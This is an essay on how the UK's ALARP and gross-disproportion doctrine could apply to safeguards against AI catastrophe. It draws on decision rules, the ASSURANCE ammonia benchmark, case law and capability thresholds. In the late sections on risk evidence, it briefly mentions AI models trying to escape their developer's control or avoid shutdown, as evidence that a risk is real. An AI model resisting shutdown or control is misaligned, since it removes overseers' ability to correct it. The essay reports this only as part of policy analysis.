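Both ceilings depend almost entirely on the highest estimate. Including Yampolskiy's 99.99% multiplies them by about ten. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.0001% changes the minimax regret ceiling by only 1% and leaves the worst-case ceiling unchanged, because the rules use expected losses, and even a thousandfold cut in a small probability removes little expected loss.

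Savage called his own rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of people who hold an opinion has no effect on its influence. In practice, he thought, one investigator would apply the rule on behalf of a field, including any opinion that specialists consider reasonable and excluding those they agree are absurd. That would be hard to do for AI catastrophe, because some specialists regard others' estimates as absurd. Savage also warned that members of a real group might misreport their probabilities to influence the result. Under the worst-case rule, one expert who says 50% instead of 10% raises the ceiling fivefold.

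Gilboa and colleagues note a common complaint that judging by the worst case is unreasonable if the set contains every probability compatible with the hard evidence. They mention using a smaller set for the final decision. An assessor might, for example, include only the medians of organised surveys. But a smaller set makes the verdict depend more on who chose its members.

Under the worst-case rule, a developer gains nothing by citing the lowest estimate and has to justify excluding the high ones. A regulator could limit the developer's choices further by fixing both the rule and which probabilities count before anyone proposes a safeguard. The test would then give a definite verdict, though people who reject the regulator's choices would have no reason to think it correct.

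### Safeguards that might do harm

The analysis so far has counted only the safeguard's monetary cost. The safeguard might also delay useful products or move customers to a less careful developer, and a rule that accounts for extreme possibilities should include these too. Otherwise the assessor is cautious about omitting the safeguard but optimistic about adopting it.

The harm a safeguard causes need not be large in absolute terms to reverse the verdict. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, the $1 billion safeguard prevents an expected 800 deaths, and at 1% it prevents 80. If it also delayed a life-saving medical advance, 767 expected deaths from the delay would reverse the verdict at 10%, and 47 would reverse it at 1%.

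A shift to careless developers is a greater difficulty because it could raise the probability of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the safeguard might lower or raise the world's risk by 0.001%, and the assessor doesn't say how likely each outcome is. When p is 10%, adopting the safeguard could add $8 billion of expected harm to its $333 million weighted cost, so the worst-case rule now rejects it. Minimax regret also rejects it, because the maximum regret is $8.3 billion from adopting the safeguard and $7.7 billion from not adopting it. Under either rule, someone could therefore defeat a safeguard by naming a way it might backfire, or require it by naming a high probability of catastrophe.

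One reply is to set an upper limit on the probability that the safeguard backfires. If that limit is 20%, the safeguard's expected benefit at a 10% probability of catastrophe is still at least $4.8 billion, so the worst-case rule again requires it. The same is true for any limit below about 48%. To omit the safeguard on these grounds, a developer would need evidence that it is nearly as likely to backfire as to succeed.

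Another reply is that some harms are easier to reverse than others. If a delayed product still arrives later, its users lose only the benefits of the intervening period, whereas humanity may never recover from the worst catastrophes. This is a reason to judge a short delay less severely than a catastrophe, but deaths during the delay still count. The reply also doesn't help when a safeguard itself makes catastrophe more likely. The symmetry objection therefore doesn't defeat robust rules in general, but it means we can't presume that they favour safeguards.

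### Harms nobody has imagined

Even a range of probabilities has to be assigned to identified events, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list what might go wrong with frontier AI. The economist Frank Knight distinguished ordinary risks from known events with unknown probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think AI presents a deeper problem, because many of the events themselves are unknown. They add that people tend to assume nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

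The objection has less force against p than against r. An assessor can define a catastrophe by its result, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, and estimate its probability without listing every cause. But someone who doesn't know the causes will struggle to say what share of them a safeguard would stop.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated procedure for reducing the number of harms that nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The agency combines these estimates with what is known from real events, publishes the result and starts on another story. Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

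In their mathematical model, an analyst who does not take part in the procedure misjudges the expected loss from imagined events by

**(π − 1) × λ × ξ**

where λ is how often such events occur, ξ is their average cost, and π is the share of the risk that the analyst notices anyway. If the events happen once in 1,000 years on average and cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of it underestimates the loss by $80 million a year. The formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no real catastrophe is available to check them against.

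They also consider estimates that are too high. An exaggerated figure could make the expected loss large enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI, and this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are fewer other estimates to dilute it. Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to help, because the underwriters can treat a vivid story sceptically and give it a very low probability.

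This makes the procedure a poor match for the worst-case rule. If new stories can add probabilities to the set but not remove them, the highest estimate can never fall. Carpenter and colleagues warn against such rules. They think a regulator should not adopt the most restrictive response merely because someone has imagined the end of the world, and should also consider how humanity would probably respond to the danger. They add that some stories may have to stay secret, since an AI system with harmful aims could avoid the actions that people have prepared for.

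The underwriters would still disagree, and the assessor would have to decide whether to admit or exclude their estimates too. The stories may be more useful for estimating r. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. An assessor could count the stories in which a proposed safeguard acts at such a point.

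## What the duty requires when the numbers do not settle it

Engineers and inspectors have applied ALARP for decades without agreeing on how likely accidents are. Experienced teams' estimates of how often the same accident will happen at the same plant can differ by a factor of thousands. Engineers and inspectors still reach decisions because duty-holders must follow established good practice before they calculate anything, and must prove gross disproportion if they want to do less than they could. AI developers have much less good practice to follow, and courts might not accept that the risk is real.

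### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

The best evidence of how far industrial risk estimates differ comes from ASSURANCE, a European benchmark that ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Seven teams analysed the risks of the same store of ammonia, a toxic gas, which supplied a fertiliser factory. One team came from HSE and the others from a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) lists the store's equipment as a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks.

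The teams worked from the same documents and made a single two-day visit to the plant. Each searched for hazards in its own way, then analysed 11 accidents the teams had agreed on. Six teams estimated how often the accidents would happen, although not every team covered every accident. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause an accident.

Five teams estimated a frequency for the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, and at first their figures differed by a factor of 20,000. Much of this difference came from mismatched assumptions rather than real disagreement. The teams had assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year while others assumed constant use. When they all assumed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the factor fell to 6. For other accidents, large differences remained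 even after the teams agreed on such details.

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per million years) | Highest estimate (per million years) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 0.4 | 13 | 33 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 0.23 | 57 | 248 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 13 | 8,000 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 0.0015 | 4.7 | about 3,100 |
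| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 0.15 | 2,100 | 14,000 |

One team's estimate accounted for most of the 14,000-fold difference. The team considered four ways the truck connection could fail, including a truck moving off by accident and a worker joining the pipes badly. Published failure data covered only one of the four, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's figure, the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest.

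The teams also used different data sources, and sometimes took different numbers from the same source. They disagreed about consequences too, with estimates of how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread from a ruptured pressurised tank ranging from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the contents escaped into the air, while others assumed the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

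When the teams combined frequencies and consequences, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Yet every team that calculated this figure put the plant above the tolerable limit, which was 10 people at that frequency. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams, so this agreement was easier to reach than it would be for a borderline plant.

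The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team's count of failures gave a very different ranking. It put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, whereas the other six all put it among the least likely.

*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes an earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990, in which 11 European teams also reached very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. In another early exercise, on the reliability of technical systems, each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. An assessor who relies on one expert's range may therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

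ASSURANCE probably overstates how much analysts disagree in ordinary practice, because they would usually have more contact with the plant's staff. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues still thought the differences were large enough to call for standard methods and common failure data across Europe (*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*).

By comparison, the spread of AI forecasts looks less unusual. The like-for-like group medians differ by a factor of 47 for 2030 and 6 for 2100, both smaller than the spread in the teams' estimates for four of the six accidents in the table. But medians hide differences within each group, and individual AI forecasts differ far more. The ammonia teams could also find many of the causes of their disagreement and remove some of them, whereas eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration barely changed anyone's estimate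 of AI risk.

### Good practice before calculation

The duty-holder at the ammonia store can fit the standard valves and couplings without knowing whether an unloading arm will fail once in 500 years or once in 7 million years. HSE tells its inspectors to check first that relevant good practice is in place, and treats it as the minimum for compliance. Inspectors can find it in official codes and guidance, recognised standards and the normal practice of the industry. Where good practice fully covers a hazard, the duty-holder does not need to weigh risks and costs explicitly, because the people who established the practice have already done so.

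If good practice is not enough, the duty-holder must consider every option for reducing the risk and adopt all those that are reasonably practicable. Inspectors often judge these options by their cost and the number of casualties they would avoid, perhaps with a crude cost-benefit analysis. Under HSE's guidance, a duty-holder cannot use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision or to undermine good practice.

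HSE also says that when uncertainty is large, or the worst case would harm many people, duty-holders should adopt measures that are "prima-facie reasonable", meaning reasonable at first sight. Inspectors apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the science is too uncertain for anyone to confidently rule out a measure by comparing its costs and benefits. A "plausible causal hypothesis" can count as good reason, so an accident need not have happened already.

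The $1 billion AI safeguard could meet both conditions. Many experts have described ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and published estimates of the probability lie on both sides of break-even. An inspector who followed this guidance would probably ask for the safeguard if there were also good reason to think it would work.

### The burden of proof

The guidance reflects the rule that the defendant bears the burden of proof. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Asquith said defendants must show gross disproportion to discharge "the onus on them". Parliament made the same rule explicit for criminal cases in section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires the accused to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done".

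Within months, an MP asked the government to reverse this rule. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, which means of protection were practicable (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975).

That reason applies well to some of the inputs for the $1 billion safeguard, because the developer knows what the safeguard costs and can test how its own models behave with it. It applies less well to the baseline probability, which depends on rivals, governments and the rest of society. The developer has no special knowledge of how they will act, but it still has to prove its case if it relies on a low figure.

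In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), a driver had died when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. The House of Lords confirmed that the prosecution only had to prove that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying a particular thing the employer did wrong. The burden then shifted to the employer to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

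Suppose a court accepts that the catastrophe is a real risk and that the 1974 Act applies to it, which is not settled. If the $1 billion safeguard would work until 2050, the developer could not use any of the four group medians for that year to prove gross disproportion, because all four are above the safeguard's break-even probability of 0.42%.

A safeguard that works only until 2030 is harder to judge. Three of the four group medians for 2030 are below 0.42%, but two of these are too close to that figure to make a compelling case under UKOPA's old checklist. An inspector could therefore still ask for the safeguard because the developer had not proved its case.

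English courts normally require a defendant with this kind of burden to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. Here, the developer should have to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk as a whole, not just that the baseline probability is more likely than not to be low. Suppose the court thinks there is a 60% chance that the baseline probability is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. The developer would win if it only had to show that the probability was more likely than not to be below 0.42%. But Asquith's test weighs the sacrifice against the risk, which includes the 40% chance that the higher figure is right. The average probability is 4.06%, at which the developer must spend up to $9.7 billion.

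The burden of proof can also work much like the worst-case rule. If a court takes every estimate from 0.1% to 10% seriously but refuses to weigh them, the developer can't prove that a safeguard with the same effect is grossly disproportionate if it costs less than $24 billion. Someone would still have to decide whether 10% belongs in the range.

### Real and hypothetical risks

The developer has to prove gross disproportion only after the prosecution has proved that a risk exists. A sceptic about AI catastrophe can therefore dispute whether the risk exists before anyone weighs costs against benefits.

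| Question | Who must prove the answer | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real risk? | The prosecution | The developer has no case to answer |
| Was it reasonably practicable to do more? | The developer | The law requires the safeguard |

In the leading example, a three-year-old boy at a private school jumped from some playground steps, injured his head, caught an infection in hospital and died. A jury convicted the headmaster under the 1974 Act, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in May 2008. New Law Journal's *R v Porter [2008] All ER (D) 249 (May)* (2008) summarises the ruling as requiring that the risk be real and not "fanciful or hypothetical".

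In *Regina v Porter*, Lord Justice Moses gave no general test for telling real risks from hypothetical ones. He considered that the steps were well built and that children had used them day after day, with the same supervision, and the evidence suggested that none had been hurt. He called the absence of any previous accident in such circumstances "highly relevant", though no single factor would decide every case.

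An uneventful record is good evidence of safety only if there have been many chances for an accident. Suppose children used the steps 100 times a day, 200 days a year, for ten years. After 200,000 uses without a serious injury, a statistician could be 95% confident that the risk was below about 1 in 67,000 per use. An AI developer could point out that no AI catastrophe has happened, but four years without one would justify the same confidence only that the annual risk was below 53%. New AI models also differ from old ones in ways that affect safety, whereas the steps stayed the same.

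A low probability does not make a risk hypothetical either. The lowest group median for 2030 is the superforecasters' 0.01% from 2022, or about 1 in 80,000 a year. Industrial assessors routinely analyse explosions that are no more likely than that. But everyone accepts that chemical plants can explode, while some experts doubt that AI could kill a tenth of humanity at all.

The prosecution would also have no accident to point to, though it usually relies on one as evidence. In the dumper-truck case, the accident helped to show that there had been a risk. According to SHP, a health and safety magazine, the Lords accepted that a prosecutor might need more evidence where nobody had been injured. The Lords also limited the duty to material risks, which CMS's *R v Chargot* describes as those that "a reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Surveys in which the median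 expert puts the probability of catastrophe at several percent would help a prosecutor to show such a risk, and so would tests in which a model tried to escape its developer's control. A chief executive's guess in an interview would be weak evidence of the size of the risk, but it could show that the company had recognised it.

### What the developer knew

*Baker v Quantum* also depended on knowledge of the risk. Mrs Baker had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory and lost some of her hearing. From 1971 to 1989 the noise there averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day. An official code of 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She claimed that the factory had been unsafe even below that limit, in breach of the Factories Act 1961.

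Baker lost by three votes to two in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). The majority judged both what was "safe" and what was reasonably practicable by the general knowledge and standards of the time. An average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a proposed European limit became widely known, and then had two years to act, so average employers were not liable before 1990. Two companies had understood by early 1983 that noise below the code's limit would damage some workers' hearing, and they were potentially liable from the start of 1985.

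The dissenting judges thought employers should have recognised the danger by 1976 from the code and other published material, and could have provided ear protection at modest cost. According to O'Leary's *Factory fit*, five of the nine judges who heard the case at its various stages would have found for Mrs Baker.

On the majority's approach, an AI developer could argue that it had met the standards of its time, but it would find it harder to argue that nobody knew of the danger. In surveys, the median AI researcher has put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, and the leaders of some AI companies have given higher figures for catastrophe. A developer whose private tests revealed a danger that others had missed might have to act sooner than its rivals, like the two better-informed knitting companies.

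O'Leary sees a perverse incentive in this. If an employer that investigates a risk becomes liable before one that doesn't, employers may be legally safer not investigating. The same incentive could discourage AI companies from running dangerous-capability tests. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by requiring every developer to run the tests.

O'Leary also reads the majority as holding that the disproportion between risk and cost need not be gross, although all five judges left the burden of proving the defence on employers. If courts applied that reading to the 1974 Act, F could fall to 1. The break-even probability for the $1 billion safeguard would then rise from 0.42% to 1.25%. The developer could omit the safeguard if the court used the superforecasters' median estimate for the period to 2050, but not if it used the median of any of the other three groups.

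### When every safeguard is uncertain

A rule that the developer must adopt every safeguard it can't rule out might demand too much. Suppose people propose 100 safeguards, each costing $1 billion. Five would each remove 0.001% of the risk and the rest would do nothing, but nobody can tell which are which. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, adopting all 100 would cost $100 billion, which is 25 times the benefit of $4 billion. The rule would still require all of them, because the developer could not prove that any particular safeguard was useless.

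A court does not have to apply the law so literally. As CASCAIDr notes, the judges in *Edwards* treated "reasonably practicable" as a narrower term than "physically possible". The developer could point out that each proposal has only a 5% chance of working, so its expected benefit is $40 million. At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to spend at most $120 million on each. It would therefore win, provided the court accepted both the 5% chance and the 1% probability of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe were 10%, the expected benefit of each proposal would be $400 million, and the developer would have to adopt all 100.

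HSE's phrase "prima-facie reasonable" can be used to shorten the list. Before the developer has to disprove a measure's value, someone should give a reason to think it works, such as a test on a real model. The reason need not be proof. A modest demonstrated effect would be enough, but not the mere possibility that the measure might help.

Developers may also object that a safeguard would send customers to a less careful rival. HSE tells its inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people, but only to the extent that the duty-holder controls that risk. A developer does not control its rivals, so on that reading it could not count the risk they create. That would stop companies from using one another's carelessness to justify their own, but it could also require a safeguard that leaves the world less safe.

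### How settled good practice is in frontier AI

An ammonia plant's operator can avoid most of these arguments by following good practice, but AI developers have less of it to rely on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, reports that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. Researchers have not reached a stable consensus on what the newer systems need, and some practices companies have adopted may undermine established risk management.

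Companies have written safety frameworks, and sixteen of them promised governments at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk. But the companies chose their own thresholds and measure the added risk of a new model against different baselines. An inspector trying to establish normal industry practice would find that developers generally test for dangerous capabilities and respond to the results, but that they have no agreed list of safeguards.

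The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the closest equivalent to the official noise code that the knitting companies relied on. A developer could cite it as evidence of the standards of the time, though a British court would not have to accept it. Even with the code, someone must still judge how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Act requires risk management measures to be "proportionate to the risks" and to account for the risks' severity and probability.

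*Baker* also shows the danger of fixing good practice too early. Following the 1972 code protected employers from liability for years while noise below its limit damaged some workers' hearing. HSE expects duty-holders to keep good practice under review as technology and knowledge change. AI changes much faster than knitting machinery did, so an AI code would need revising far more often than one for noise.

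### Capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. They still give probabilities a role. They propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set the capability threshold, and finally test its models against the threshold.

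Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. It would trace the steps from a model's abilities to such a weapon and estimate the level of ability at which the increase would exceed that limit. It could then test models for that level of ability instead of estimating the probability again for each decision. It would also agree in advance what safeguards to add if a model reached that level.

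The main advantage of a capability threshold is that people can measure a model's abilities more reliably than the probability of a catastrophe. Setting the threshold early also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once a profitable model is ready. But any error in the risk estimate used to set the threshold remains. If the true increase in risk is ten times the company's estimate, a model that just reaches the threshold adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, not 0.01.

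A company could also choose a low estimate of the risk when it sets the threshold. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest giving each assessor only one step to estimate, such as acquiring the ingredients or releasing the weapon, which would make it harder for an assessor to aim for a convenient total.

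*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that a capability threshold mainly captures whether harm is possible, and often leaves out what affects its likelihood, such as how many people want to cause it. Unless the threshold is linked to particular accidents, it is hard to justify one safeguard over another or to decide how strong a safeguard should be. A threshold could settle the case of the $1 billion safeguard only if a regulator or the industry had already decided that any model with a certain ability must have that safeguard. The threshold would then be part of good practice, and the developer would no longer need to calculate.

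### If nobody can limit the risk

Someone might go further and argue that a developer who can't put an upper limit on the risk should not proceed at all. The structure of ALARP gives this some support, because a duty-holder may weigh costs against benefits only when the risk is below the level HSE considers unacceptable, normally a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. A developer who can't show that the risk is below that level has not shown that the balancing test applies.

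The group medians are close enough to the limit for this to matter. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and everyone is equally likely to die, the LEAP experts' median of 2% by 2050 gives each person a risk of about 1 in 12,000 a year. The AI models' median of 6% gives about 1 in 4,000, which is above the limit.

But those figures cover the whole AI industry, and HSE's limits apply to individual plants. A developer responsible for a fifth of the risk would reach 1 in 10,000 only if the total probability by 2050 were 12%. It would have to rule out higher probabilities, which many safety researchers would not accept. Five such developers could also each stay within the limit while the industry as a whole exceeded it.

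The argument goes too far if ignorance alone is enough to stop a project. Nobody can put a firm limit on the risk of a truly new technology, and HSE's precautionary principle still requires a good reason to expect serious harm. The argument is more persuasive when there is already evidence of danger. If a model has tried to avoid being shut down, for instance, it could be reasonable to require its developer to show that it can contain the model before making it more capable.

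### The draft American bill

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Politico published the confidential text that month. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

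The word "imminent" would make some of the most worrying estimates irrelevant. A 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050 could justify an expensive safeguard under the gross disproportion test, but it would not show that a catastrophe was about to happen. Even with estimates for the next few years, the government would have to persuade a judge that the high ones were right, and it would probably lose if experts still disagreed as widely as they do now.

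The comparison with British law is not exact. Blocking a model is more drastic than requiring its developer to add a safeguard, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence before blocking one. British prosecutors also have to prove that a risk is real before the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. But once they do, a developer who can show only that experts disagree has not proved gross disproportion and must adopt the safeguard. Under the draft bill, the same disagreement would allow the developer to release the model.
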